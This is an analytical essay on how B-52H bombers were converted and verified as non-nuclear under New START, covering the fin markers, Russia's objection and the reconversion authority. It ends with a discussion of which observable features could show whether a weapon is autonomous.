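A mechanical obstacle would have been much harder to design, because the B-52 uses the same bay and pylons for nuclear and conventional weapons. A fitting that kept nuclear cruise missiles off a pylon could easily have kept off conventional ones too, such as those seven B-52Gs used to attack Iraq in January 1991.

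The Air Force was also adding conventional capability to the B-52H at the time of the first conversions. The pylons already had digital connections for satellite-guided bombs, but the bomb bay still had analogue wiring. An upgrade let the bay carry these bombs too, and an instructor at Barksdale told Air Recognition that this increased the aircraft's range, because weapons cause less drag inside the bay than under the wings. Blocking part of the bay to satisfy the treaty would have worked against this upgrade.

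The treaty's standard and the Air Force's interest therefore both favoured changing the electronics and leaving the structure alone. This choice mainly burdened Russian inspectors, who had to judge whether removing a few electrical parts made a bomber incapable of a nuclear mission when its bay and pylons could still hold the same weapons.

### The fins

Before the work began, the Air Force said the conversion would also leave a sign visible from outside the aircraft. "It's basically going to be a box," Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, told an audience in Orlando, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He said it would let people tell which aircraft the Air Force had modified.

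Nuclear-capable B-52Hs can be recognised in photographs by a fin on each side of the rear fuselage, several metres ahead of the tail. Each fin is a horizontal triangle about 30 centimetres long and sits on a blister, a small bulge in the aircraft's skin. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, who first drew public attention to the fins, calls them "New START fins". They are reportedly antennas for old jamming equipment and no longer work.

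Converted aircraft do not have fins in this position. Kristensen writes that mechanics removed them and refitted them lower on the fuselage.

The fins, which are nonfunctioning antennas, are externally observable differences, like the wing-root fairings on the B-52G. They are not FRODs, because the nuclear mission does not depend on them. A nuclear-capable B-52H could still launch 20 nuclear cruise missiles with both fins removed, and attaching them to a converted aircraft would not give its crew the switch needed to enable a weapon.

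Scappatura and Tanter also class the fins as non-functional differences, and contrast them with FRODs in the weapons bay, pylons and launchers. They use the term FROD more loosely than SALT II did, because a missing connector inside an aircraft is not visible by satellite. By the 1979 definition, the converted B-52H has no publicly known FROD, since only inspectors can see its functional difference and the fins have no function.

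New START permitted this combination, and the fins may be visible from space anyway. A 30-centimetre fin would have been near the limit of what the best American satellites could detect in 1979. Satellites have improved since then, and a horizontal fin's widest surface faces upward. A fin moved to the lower fuselage would be harder to see from above.

Fins in the upper position identify the nuclear aircraft. Someone who cannot make them out in a blurred photograph may mistake a nuclear bomber for a converted one, which is more dangerous than the reverse mistake. A clear view of a relocated fin would be better evidence because it would be a positive sign of conversion. That view is much easier to get from the ground than from a satellite.

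### Identifying the fleet from photographs

Scappatura and Tanter set out to classify every active B-52H, mainly for the benefit of countries that host the aircraft. The United States neither confirms nor denies that a particular aircraft is carrying nuclear weapons. Under New START it gave Russia information about which bombers were nuclear-capable, but it did not publish a list for the citizens of host countries such as Australia and Britain.

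The researchers used photographs already online, some by aviation enthusiasts and others from military publicity. For each aircraft, they looked for one main photograph and at least one supporting photograph. They cropped the main photograph to show the rear fuselage, the tail number and the nose number, so that a reader could check both the fin and the aircraft's identity.

The date of each photograph mattered because a bomber photographed with fins before March 2017 might still have been waiting for conversion. The researchers preferred photographs from after 5 February 2018, when the treaty's limits took effect, because for the months in between they had only the American government's statement that the work was complete. They rated each classification as follows.

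| Confidence | Requirements for the photograph |
|---|---|
| High | From after 5 February 2018, with a legible aircraft number and a date confirmed by the image file or an official source |
| Moderate | The same, but from between 1 March 2017 and 5 February 2018 |
| Low | From after 1 March 2017, with a legible number but no confirmation of the date |
| Very low | From after 1 March 2017, but with no legible number |
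| None | No photograph, no date, a date before 1 March 2017, or no clear view of where the fin would be |

The researchers classified 46 active aircraft as nuclear-capable and 30 as conventional-only, matching the numbers the United States had declared. They had high confidence in 75 of the 76 classifications. The exception was 60-0018, a bomber at Minot. A photograph dated November 2022 clearly shows its fin, but the image file has no data to confirm the date, and the researchers could not find a suitable second photograph. For aircraft in storage, they accepted the American declaration.

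Adding up the aircraft in their list by base shows why a mark on the aircraft was necessary.

| Main base | Nuclear-capable | Conventional-only |
|---|---|---|
| Barksdale, Louisiana | 22 | 25 |
| Minot, North Dakota | 21 | 5 |
| Edwards, California | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 30 |

Under START I's 100-kilometre rule, an observer could infer something about an aircraft's role from its base. But in 2024, five converted B-52Hs were at Minot, which stores nuclear weapons for bombers, and Barksdale had almost equal numbers of converted and nuclear-capable B-52Hs. Chambers had said early on that the Air Force saw a benefit in keeping converted aircraft in both of its B-52 wings. This mix meant that an observer could learn very little about a bomber's role from its base.

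The fins have already helped correct a public mistake. In March 2023 a Voice of America correspondent reported that a nuclear-capable B-52 had exercised with South Korean forces over the Yellow Sea. Kristensen replied that the aircraft in the South Korean defence ministry's video was 60-0025, which had no fins and was one of the 41 converted bombers. The correction mattered because the correspondent had presented the flight as a show of American strength on the Korean peninsula.

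All of this depends on the researchers being right that the fin marks a bomber as nuclear-capable. Kristensen told them that, to his knowledge, no public document explicitly says so. He based his own account on what Air Force officials had told him on several occasions. Scappatura and Tanter found that many B-52 researchers and aircraft photographers had heard similar things informally from Air Force personnel.

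Some evidence does not depend on these conversations. The Air Force announced the conversion of 61-0021, and a photograph of that aircraft from September 2022 shows no fin. The Defense Department's caption for a 2019 photograph of 60-0001, which has fins, describes the bomber as nuclear-capable. The overall split of 46 to 30 would also be a remarkable coincidence if the fins were unrelated to nuclear status.

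The match is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the researchers knew the official numbers before they started. They also compared their list with an earlier one by the aviation writer Jon Lake, found many differences, and resolved them with him. Still, they published their photographic sources, so anyone who doubts a classification can check it against the photographs. The informal explanation of the fins is very probably correct.

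The study therefore gives strong evidence of which bombers the United States presents as converted, but it cannot show that mechanics removed the switch from any of them. Scappatura and Tanter acknowledge this, and describe the missing fin as a signal of substantive changes inside the aircraft, which inspectors would have to verify.

The method could also stop working. It needs a legible aircraft number as well as a view of the fuselage, and the researchers warned that the Air Force might remove or disguise the numbers. By 2023 there were already reports of American transport aircraft flying without tail numbers and of Russian bombers shown in Russian media with blurred or unfamiliar numbers. Since New START expired, the United States has had no treaty obligation to keep the fins consistent with an aircraft's status, so a photograph taken today is weaker evidence of nuclear capability than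 an equally sharp one from 2024.

### From the exhibited aircraft to the fleet

A Russian analyst who saw a B-52H without fins and concluded that it could not use nuclear weapons was relying on three assumptions, which Scappatura and Tanter set out:

1. The changes to the exhibited aircraft really did remove its nuclear capability.
2. The Air Force made the same changes to the other converted aircraft.
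3. The absence of fins reliably identifies the aircraft that have the changes.

Each assumption needs its own evidence. At the exhibition in September 2015, inspectors could look at the altered parts and hear an explanation of what those parts did. This was the only direct test of whether the method worked, and Russia did not accept the result. If the method was inadequate, repeating it perfectly on 40 more bombers would not have made it adequate.

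Even if the method was sound, the exhibition provided no evidence about those 40 bombers. Russian inspectors could examine them too, but their yearly quota of short-notice inspections also had to cover American missiles and submarines, so they would probably have checked only a sample.

A hypothetical case shows how much a sample could establish. Suppose that the Air Force declared 41 aircraft converted but secretly left four of them unchanged, and that inspectors examined 10 of the 41 at random. They would miss all four only if all four were among the 31 aircraft they did not examine. The chance of this is

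(31/41) × (30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) ≈ 0.31,

or about 31 per cent. The inspectors would have a better than two-in-three chance of finding at least one unconverted bomber, which might be enough to deter a government that feared exposure. It would not be enough to certify the fleet. To bring the chance of missing all four below 5 per cent, they would have to examine 21 aircraft, just over half.

The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise an unconverted aircraft when they examine one. This assumption would be safe if the difference were a missing wing, but it is less so when the difference is a switch and some connectors, especially if the inspectors doubt that they understand the equipment. If they had only an even chance of recognising each unconverted bomber they examined, the chance of missing all four would rise from 31 to about 59 per cent.

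Such a deception would have had modest military value. Four B-52Hs have room for 80 cruise missiles, but the United States had only about 500 available for its 46 declared nuclear bombers, or 10 to 11 each. Four more bombers would mostly have spread the same missiles over more aircraft. The deception would still have been a serious violation, and its discovery would have cast doubt on the other 37 conversions.

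The fins do not help with either of these problems, because mechanics could have taken the fins off all 41 aircraft and left the switches in four of them, and the photographs would look the same. But the fins do show anyone with a good camera whether the United States has declared a particular bomber converted. An inspector who found a working code enabling switch on an aircraft without fins would have caught the United States in a false declaration about a specific serial number, and the Air Force could not have claimed that the bomber was still waiting for conversion.

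## Russia's objection and the return of nuclear capability

Russian inspectors saw the first converted B-52H in September 2015 and were unconvinced by the conversion. Russia raised its doubts in private, and the disagreement became public only on 5 February 2018, the day the New START limits took effect. Russia and the United States had still not settled it when the treaty expired eight years later. By then, Congress had allowed the US Air Force to undo the conversions.

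### The complaint from 2015 to 2023

In February 2018, Podvig wrote on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018), that Russia's concerns had led to a demonstration under New START, presumably of the B-52H and submarine procedures. In a second post on the site that April (2018), he reported that the governments had considered a joint statement in 2017 to record that they "agreed to disagree", but they did not issue one.

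On 5 February 2018 both governments announced that they had met the treaty's limits. The Russian Foreign Ministry added that the United States had done so partly by converting weapons in such a way that Russia "cannot confirm that these strategic arms have been rendered incapable" of nuclear use. A later statement listed 41 B-52Hs and 56 Trident missile launch tubes that the US Navy had closed on its submarines. The ministry did not regard such conversions as real reductions, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency.

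Russia's position then hardened. In April 2018 Vladimir Ermakov, director of the ministry's arms control department, said that Russia would discuss an extension only once the United States had fully returned to the "spirit and the letter" of the treaty.

Russia returned to the exhibition in a paper it sent to Washington in December 2018, which the Wall Street Journal published a month later. According to the passage that The War Zone quotes, the inspectors at the exhibition could not verify that the American procedures made a heavy bomber incapable of employing nuclear armaments. MPR News (2019) reported that in February 2019 Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, complained that the United States had stonewalled repeated requests for a verifiable way to rule out converting the weapons back.

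Ryabkov complained that converted bombers could later regain their nuclear capability, whereas the wording of February and December 2018 concerned what inspectors could establish about the aircraft's current state. That wording did not allege that a converted B-52H could still use nuclear weapons. Answering one complaint could have made the other worse. If American officials had explained exactly what the missing switch did, Russian inspectors might have accepted that the bomber could not use nuclear weapons without it, but also seen how easily a mechanic could put it back.

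Ryabkov said that in the worst case the converted weapons could carry 1,286 warheads. He seems to have assumed full loads of eight warheads on each of 56 Trident missiles and 20 cruise missiles on each of 41 bombers. That comes to 1,268, his figure with two digits swapped. Almost two-thirds of that total would have been on the bombers, and the United States did not have the missiles to arm them.

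Despite Ermakov's condition, Russia agreed in February 2021 to extend the treaty for five years with the dispute unresolved. Two years later each side was accusing the other. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023), issued on 8 February, rejected American allegations that Russia was violating New START, and Russia suspended its participation later that month. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026), issued on the day the treaty expired, attributed the suspension partly to "the unsatisfactory state of affairs" in carrying out certain aspects of the treaty, probably including the conversions. The War Zone, however, describes American military aid to Ukraine as the main reason, and the 2021 extension suggests that Russia was willing to tolerate the B-52H problem when it wanted the treaty.

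### What the dispute meant for the count

If Russia was right, the converted weapons should have stayed in the American totals. The table adds them to the figures the United States released for 5 February 2018, as reported by the Arms Control Association. It assumes that all 41 bombers would have counted as deployed and that the closed submarine tubes held no missiles.

| | Limit | Declared | With 41 B-52Hs | With 41 B-52Hs and 56 tubes |
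|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,350 | 1,391 | 1,391 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 652 | 693 | 693 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 800 | 800 | 841 | 897 |

The United States would have met the first two limits even if converted bombers had counted. But it had declared exactly 800 under the third, so counting even one converted bomber would have put it over that limit. A bomber that mechanics can quickly rearm is very close to the spare capacity that the third limit was meant to restrict.

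### The American reply and the treaty's wording

The United States replied that New START did not explicitly require a conversion to be irreversible, and that Russia could send inspectors to check that the change was still in place for as long as the treaty lasted. Podvig reported this argument about the submarine tubes, but it applies just as well to bombers.

The United States was right that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible. The treaty set no minimum time or cost for undoing a conversion, so a bomber incapable of employing nuclear weapons on the day of the inspection could meet the standard even if a mechanic could have restored that capability within a week.

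The point about inspections was a good answer in 2018, when Russian teams were still visiting American bases, but became a poor one after the visits stopped in 2020. Russia bears much of the responsibility for the failure to resume them.

However, being temporarily "incapable" of employing nuclear weapons was not enough to remove a bomber from the count under New START. A nuclear bomber in a repair shop with its engines removed cannot employ nuclear weapons, but it still counted toward the limit of 800. The owner also had to convert the aircraft in such a manner "that the other Party can confirm the results".

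This phrase is the best support for the Russian position. Podvig argued at first that Russia "probably has a point", because the requirement only makes sense if Russia has to agree that a procedure works. He still thought so, but was less sure, after a reader pointed him to the protocol's list of procedures for submarine launchers, any one of which an owner could use. He also noted that the treaty required the owner to give a demonstration but did not require the demonstration to be convincing.

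The most sensible reading of "can confirm" is probably that a competent inspector acting in good faith should be able to reach a conclusion from what the owner shows. On that reading, the American conversion may have been sound and still have failed to meet the requirement, because the Russians could not tell from the exhibition whether it was sound. Neither side's preferred reading works as well. Requiring that the inspecting side be satisfied would have given Russia a veto that the rest of the procedure did not, while requiring only that inspectors have a chance to look would let an owner show them a panel of unexplained electronics and claim to have complied.

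New START had no independent body to settle the dispute. The Bilateral Consultative Commission could discuss a procedure, but it consisted of the two governments that disagreed. As Podvig understands it, the treaty left out more specific procedures partly because Russia had complained about the cost of conversion and elimination under START I, which would mean that Russia helped create the flexibility it later objected to.

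Russia's complaint was probably sincere in 2015, and by 2018 it had also become a useful bargaining point. Russia raised the matter in private long before it could gain anything in public, and its description of the American modifications appears to be accurate. Still, the inspectors may not have been really baffled. The War Zone points out that the Russian government is notorious for breaking arms treaties and for deflecting criticism by accusing others.

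### Why electronics convince less than a blocked pylon

On the B-1B, an inspector could look at the sleeve in an attachment point and see that the old pylon would not fit. If there was any doubt, mechanics could try to attach a pylon. The inspector only had to check whether the parts fit together, which required no knowledge of American nuclear weapons.

A missing switch on a B-52H is evidence of a different kind. To conclude from it that the bomber cannot use a nuclear weapon, an inspector has to know that:

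- the missing part really was the switch that enables the weapons;
- the enabling command had no other route, such as a second panel or the bomber's computers;
- ground crews could not enable the weapon before take-off;
- the capped wires do not lead to another working control.

Nobody can learn these things by looking at where the switch used to be. An inspector needs wiring diagrams, an explanation of how the system works, and some reason to believe both. American officials had a strong reason to withhold this information, since a full explanation would have revealed to Russia how American crews enable nuclear weapons.

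Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose an inspector initially thinks a genuine conversion and a sham are equally likely. A government that had hidden a second switch would readily remove the first, so the inspector expects to find the first switch missing in every genuine conversion and in 90 per cent of shams. Finding it missing therefore raises the probability of a genuine conversion from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent. A pylon that will not fit is much harder to fake. If the fitting would fail in every genuine conversion but in only 2 per cent of shams, a failed fitting raises the probability from 50 per cent to 98 per cent.

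The B-1B conversion also relied partly on missing connectors inside the weapons bays, but Russia's February 2018 statement did not include the B-1B. The Air Force had converted the whole fleet and the treaty provided for yearly checks, so there were other reasons to believe that the B-1B had left the nuclear force.

Podvig similarly wrote that there are arguably other ways to tell that a bomber has moved to conventional missions. He presumably meant where it is based and what its crews practise. Those signs were weakest for the B-52H, because converted and nuclear-capable aircraft shared bases and used the same types of pylon. Russia therefore had to depend on the electronics to tell them apart.

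### Section 1626

In 2023 a commission set up by Congress to review American nuclear forces called for planning to reconvert certain B-52Hs, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*. In the summer of 2024 the House and Senate armed services committees put reconversion into their defence bills for fiscal year 2025. Supporters argued that serious negotiations with Russia were unlikely and that the United States should prepare for a future without New START.

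The Senate committee wanted to direct the Air Force to begin reconverting the bombers, according to Liang's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion* (2025). The negotiators who merged the two bills kept the Senate provision but made it "permissive rather than directive" (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Final Summary*, 2024). Section 1626 of the act, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024, therefore permits the secretary of the Air Force to reconvert the bombers but does not require it.

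If the secretary uses this authority, the section quoted by Scappatura and Tanter requires the work to begin no later than 30 days after New START expires and finish by 31 December 2029. The War Zone wrote that the provisions did not indicate how long the work would take, but the quoted text is better evidence, and Albon had reported the same timetable from the bills in August 2024. The 30 days ended on 7 March 2026, and it is not obvious how that affects a later decision, although Scappatura and Tanter note that the section has no expiry date and presume that it remains in force.

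The same act that made it easier to restore the bombers' nuclear capability also restricted what the United States could tell Russia about its forces under New START. According to Liang, negotiators softened the original House ban so that the government could still share data if this was in the national interest or if Russia resumed its own notifications.

### The cost and the effect on the force

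The act added $4.5 million for the work, which matches the Air Force's estimate for about 30 aircraft. Liang counts 40 bombers, including the ten in storage, which would lower the cost per aircraft from $150,000 to $112,500. The Air Force's estimate is more useful, because an aircraft that has spent years in the desert needs much more than a switch before it can fly a nuclear mission.

Brian Knight, a senior official in the B-52 programme office, told reporters in 2024 that the Air Force knew how to do the work and that it was "relatively easy". He said mechanics could probably do it while the bombers were in the depot for planned maintenance. Brigadier General Erik Quigley, who oversaw the Air Force's bomber programmes, said this would take some planning because the depot usually sets its schedule two years in advance.

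The depot would have to complete one aircraft about every six and a half weeks to finish 30 between March 2026 and the end of 2029. That pace probably depends more on when each bomber is due for maintenance than on how long the modification takes, so the Air Force could presumably go faster in a crisis.

Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, opposed the idea. He said it would be expensive and could disrupt the modernisation of the B-52, and that the Defense Department was not interested. Opponents also worried that planning for a larger nuclear force would complicate future treaty negotiations.

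The Air Force's estimate makes the objection about money look weak, since reconversion would have added less than 0.4 per cent to the $1.2 billion that the same act provided for other B-52 upgrades. But the estimate probably covers only the aircraft, not the trained crews, guards and maintenance staff that a larger nuclear force would need. Smith's point about disruption is stronger, because the bombers will also be out of service while they get new engines and radars.

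If the Air Force reconverted all 30 active bombers, the nuclear-capable fleet would rise from 46 to 76. The numbers may now be 45 and 75, because the bomber that crashed in June 2026 was probably one of the nuclear-capable test aircraft. After the crash, the Air Force planned to resume testing the B-52's new radar with a second bomber (Novelly, 2026, *Air Force will resume B-52 radar testing with second bomber*).

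Scappatura and Tanter calculate that 76 bombers would have room on their racks and pylons for 1,520 cruise missiles, up from 920, but there are not enough missiles to fill them. If the Air Force spread about 500 missiles evenly over the larger fleet, each bomber would carry fewer than seven, compared with almost 11 now.

For now, reconversion would increase the number of launching aircraft but not the number of warheads. That would still have military value, because an enemy would have more aircraft to find and the Air Force could keep more of them in maintenance without reducing the nuclear force. The number of warheads would grow only if the United States also bought more missiles. It is developing the Long Range Standoff missile to replace its present cruise missile, and the end of New START removed the legal limit on how many bombers could carry the new one.

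### Since the treaty expired

In June 2025 General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said that there might be "a direction to provide additional capacity" on bombers and land-based missiles after the treaty ended, and that his command was ready to carry it out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends* reported the remark.

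After the treaty expired in February 2026, the command told The War Zone that it could convert the entire B-52 fleet "if directed by the President", but that it would not comment on the posture of its forces. The US government had not then set out any specific plans to enlarge the arsenal, and there appears to have been no public order to reconvert the bombers since. Because the command does not comment on its posture, the lack of an announcement is only moderate evidence that no work has begun.

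Congress has shown more interest in the submarines. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a briefing on progress in returning the closed Trident tubes to use. It lists no comparable request about the B-52H. An Air Force study planned for fiscal year 2027 would examine future B-52 requirements, a new heavy bomber, or both, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Analyze Options for New Bomber* (2026).

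Construction at the bases may be a better sign of American intentions than the aircraft. In *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) expect the Air Force to add nuclear storage at Barksdale, Ellsworth and Dyess over the next decade. Barksdale was home to 25 of the 30 active conventional-only B-52Hs in 2024. If those aircraft were reconverted, they would be much more useful with nuclear weapons stored on the same base. Building a storage site is also far easier to see by satellite than a switch in a cockpit. However, the new storage does not prove that the Air Force plans to reconvert the conventional-only B-52Hs, because Barksdale also has 22 nuclear-capable ones.

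A political agreement to keep the old limits might not have prevented reconversion. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits on deployed weapons for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump at first said it sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires." The last figures the United States published, for March 2023, showed 662 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,419 warheads. Adding 30 reconverted bombers would have raised these to 692 and 1,449, still below the limits of 700 and 1,550. The offer would not have restored inspections either.

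Restoring nuclear capability would also affect countries that American bombers visit. Australia belongs to a nuclear-weapon-free zone under the Treaty of Rarotonga, which prohibits stationing nuclear weapons but lets each government allow visits by foreign aircraft. Some of the B-52Hs that fly there cannot use nuclear weapons and are identifiable by their missing fins. Scappatura and Tanter warn that within four years every visiting B-52 could be nuclear-capable. The fins would then no longer distinguish between visiting B-52s, and an Australian government could no longer cite an aircraft's type as reassurance.

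### A loophole or a hedge

Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot, has described the conversion as "a hedge against future uncertainty". He considers it an advantage of bombers that the Air Force can refit them with nuclear components. In this view, the conversion was meant to be easy to reverse. New START had a fixed term, and a government that expects a treaty to end has good reason to keep equipment it may want afterwards.

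Russia saw the same fact as a loophole, because the United States had lowered its count without giving up much. Scappatura and Tanter think the apparent ease of reconversion underlines Russia's concern about verification.

The $150,000 estimate only partly supports Russia's objection. A bomber without its enabling switch is incapable of nuclear missions until someone replaces the switch, however quick the job is. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about whether the 41 aircraft met the treaty's standard in 2017, but much better evidence about how well the conversion worked as a restraint. While inspectors could visit, the United States could not have rearmed a large part of the fleet without a serious risk of discovery. Once the visits stopped, Russia had to rely on the time and effort that reconversion would take, which the Air Force had kept low.

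The United States wanted to keep the option of restoring the bombers to nuclear service, and the text allowed it to. But the limit of 800 was meant to restrain this kind of reserve, and it did not cover 41 aircraft that could return to nuclear service after a modest repair. The United States probably complied with the wording on reversibility while defeating some of the purpose of the limit.

### Tighter rules for a later treaty

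Podvig suggested that if the United States wanted to exclude its submarine tubes from the count, it should fill them with concrete or do something similar. START II took this approach with Russian missile silos. The approach works poorly for bombers because the owner wants to keep using the bay and pylons. Podvig also accepts that converting a bomber is never truly irreversible.

A treaty could instead specify the evidence of conversion. Before signing, the two sides could agree on which parts the owner must remove from each type of bomber, what each part does and what inspectors may examine. With such terms, the dispute over the B-52H would have come up during the negotiations, when the United States still needed Russia's signature, rather than at an exhibition four years after the treaty took effect. The two sides would have to give up some secrecy and flexibility. American officials also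 want China in any future agreement, and might be even less willing to explain their nuclear electronics to two rivals than to one.

Alternatively, a bomber could stay in the count until the other side accepts its conversion. This would give force to the words "can confirm", but would let a hostile government block sound conversions for political reasons. A deadline would limit the delay, though the owner could then wait for it to pass.

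START I's shared cap of 75 on converted and training bombers avoided some of this difficulty. The American programme under New START would have exceeded that cap. The 41 converted B-52Hs and the 62 B-1Bs in service in 2017 total 103, so the United States would have had to eliminate at least 28 bombers or keep them in the nuclear count.

The most practical change may be to treat a reversible conversion as spare capacity. A converted bomber would leave the totals for deployed bombers and warheads but stay in the wider total, which New START capped at 800. Under this rule, counting only the converted B-52Hs would have put the United States at 841 in February 2018, and it would have had to give up 41 other launchers or bombers to comply. To remove a converted bomber from every total, its owner would have to eliminate it or accept an agreed change that was much harder to reverse. The inspecting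 side would still want to see the electronics, but a mistake about them would no longer leave a bomber entirely uncounted.

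## Whether autonomous weapons look different from human-operated ones

The United States converted its bombers by removing or blocking parts needed for nuclear missions but not conventional ones. The same approach would work for autonomous weapons only if they needed some part that human-operated weapons did not.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This is close to the US Defense Department's definition, last updated in 2023. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with military robots, says the department's definition is the most commonly cited one, but notes that there is no accepted standard for judging whether a particular system is a fully autonomous weapon.

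A drone that flies itself does not necessarily meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) describes armed drones that take off, follow a route and land on their own while a person watching their video decides what to attack. Evidence that a drone can navigate on its own therefore does not show that it can choose targets.

Selecting a target is harder to define. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) divided an attack into steps such as acquiring, identifying, tracking, prioritising and engaging a target. They proposed calling a weapon autonomous if it performed any of these steps independently, and fully autonomous if it performed them all. They also complained that an earlier version of the Defense Department's directive did not make clear whether an operator had to move a cursor over a target's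 image to "select" it, or only had to say "go" when a single group of targets was in view.

An important borderline case for verification is a weapon that finds, identifies and ranks targets, then waits for a human's "go" before attacking. It needs the same sensors and computer as a weapon that attacks without waiting. Gubrud and Altmann concluded that turning the first into the second might only require changing a software setting.

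### What each part can show

The table lists the parts an observer might look for, and what the observer could conclude from each.

| Part | If the weapon has it | If the weapon lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit or crew space | May still have an automatic mode | Either remote-controlled or autonomous |
| Sensor that can detect targets | Either remote-controlled or autonomous | Cannot find targets by itself |
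| Specialised AI chip | May only help with navigation or video | Less likely to recognise difficult targets by itself |
| Radio receiver | A person may be able to intervene, but may not have to | Nobody can choose a target by radio after launch |
| Fibre-optic cable | A person can probably control it, but may not have to | No conclusion |
| Ground station with a crew | The crew may choose targets or only supervise | Either autonomous or aimed before launch |

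A missing cockpit is easy to see, and Gubrud and Altmann thought inspectors could readily verify a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles. Altmann later added that bomb bays, hard points and machine guns would show whether an uncrewed vehicle could carry weapons. Their absence closely resembles a FROD on a tanker, because a drone with nowhere to put a weapon cannot attack in any mode. Looking for these features would work less well for small drones that carry a warhead inside the body.

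Governments are unlikely to accept such a ban. Altmann estimates that about 40 countries own armed uncrewed aircraft and that about 30 make or are developing their own. If a treaty allowed remote-controlled weapons, a missing cockpit would not show that a drone was autonomous, because remote-controlled drones lack one too. A crew does not rule out autonomy either, because some crewed warships have guns that can find and shoot at incoming missiles automatically.

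Sensors are more closely tied to the choice of target. A missile whose only sensor is a satellite navigation receiver can fly to coordinates that a person gave it, but it cannot find a target on its own. The lack of a suitable sensor could therefore rule out autonomous targeting, much as the lack of a bomb bay and pylons rules out bombing. The exception is a missile that receives its targets from another aircraft or a ground radar, because a computer elsewhere might be choosing them.

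Human operators need sensors too, so a weapon's sensors may not show whether it is autonomous. A remote-controlled drone has a camera so that its operator can see, and targeting software could use the same camera. Scharre and Lamberth note in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Center for a New American Security, 2022) that an observer may be able to see the sensors on an autonomous vehicle but not the algorithm that uses them.

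The computer is inside the weapon, so examining it requires an inspection or a captured weapon. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for chips designed specially for AI. Finding one would not prove that the weapon is autonomous, since a person might still choose its targets. But Kallenborn considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence that a weapon lacks autonomous capabilities.

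That goes too far as a general rule. Loitering munitions, small uncrewed aircraft that circle an area looking for a target and destroy themselves in the attack, first appeared in the 1980s and 1990s. Some hunted radars without an operator long before specialised AI chips were common. They could do this because comparing a radio signal with a stored list takes little computing power. Kallenborn also mentions that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

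The absence of an AI chip is better evidence that a weapon cannot autonomously attack targets that are hard to recognise, such as soldiers among civilians. Even then, it mainly suggests that the weapon could not attack them accurately. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) points out that terrorist groups would not need military precision, so a crude program might be good enough for them.

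AI chips will probably also become a weaker sign of autonomy as manufacturers put them in more remote-controlled drones to process video or navigate without satellites. The B-1B's pylons lost much of their value as evidence in the same way once the Air Force had a conventional use for them.

The lack of any radio receiver or cable is more informative. Kallenborn calls it strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously, though the drone could also have been flying to fixed coordinates. If it also has a sensor for finding targets, few explanations other than autonomy remain. One is that a person aimed it at a particular target before launch, as with a heat-seeking missile. Gubrud and Altmann would class such a weapon as merely automatic.

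A working receiver does not rule out autonomy, because the operator may use it only to change the search area or call off an attack. An observer also cannot be sure from the outside that an antenna works, as the fins on the B-52H illustrate. Radio silence in flight is some evidence of autonomy, though a remote-controlled drone might also be silent on the way to its target. Altmann and Sauer expect radio silence to make autonomous weapons harder to detect.

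A fibre-optic cable is a more obvious link. The drone unwinds the cable from a spool as it flies, and the cable carries video to the operator and commands back. It is good evidence that a person can control the drone, but not that a person has to, because software on board could still choose a target while the cable was attached or after it broke. The absence of a cable shows very little, since a remote-controlled drone can use radio instead.

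A ground station that fills a truck or a shelter may be the easiest part of a drone system for a satellite to find, but some operators control drones from a tablet. The people at a station might be choosing targets or only planning routes and watching for faults, and they look the same in both cases.

### Counting attacks and operators

The number of operators is more useful as evidence when many weapons attack at once. Altmann suggests treating it as a warning sign if a swarm splits into more independent groups than a realistic number of operators could control. Kallenborn similarly doubts that people could control or coordinate hundreds of drones individually.

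The rate of attacks could help observers infer whether software guides some of the drones. To use invented numbers, if guiding a drone through its final attack takes an operator two minutes, ten operators could complete at most 50 attacks in ten minutes. If observers counted 200 attacks in that time, the attacker must have had at least 40 operators or used software for some of the guidance.

That software might not have chosen any targets. Kallenborn notes that drones flying to programmed coordinates could produce much the same effect as a swarm. Observers would have better evidence of autonomy if the drones changed course in response to events, for example by turning away from a vehicle that had already been hit to attack another nearby. Even then, a person might have approved the whole group of vehicles in advance, and whether the drones selected the target would depend on how selection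 is defined.

Reaction time is another possible sign of autonomy. According to Altmann, an autonomous weapon could react within seconds or fractions of a second, while remote control adds seconds of communication delay and perhaps minutes of human thought. A drone that repeatedly attacked vehicles half a second after they came into view would be hard to explain as remote-controlled. A government could hide this by programming in a delay, but the weapon would then lose some of the speed that made autonomy attractive.

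### Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes two loitering munitions, the Harpy and the Harop, that come close to a controlled comparison. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes the Harpy as "fully autonomous". Its brochure *HAROP* (2025) describes an attack controlled by a remote operator, who can abort it.

The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), an article prepared with IAI's help, explains how the Harpy works. Soldiers program it on the ground and launch it from a canister, usually on a truck. It flies to a set area and circles there, comparing the radar signals it receives with a database of known air defence systems. When it finds a match, it dives on the radar, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

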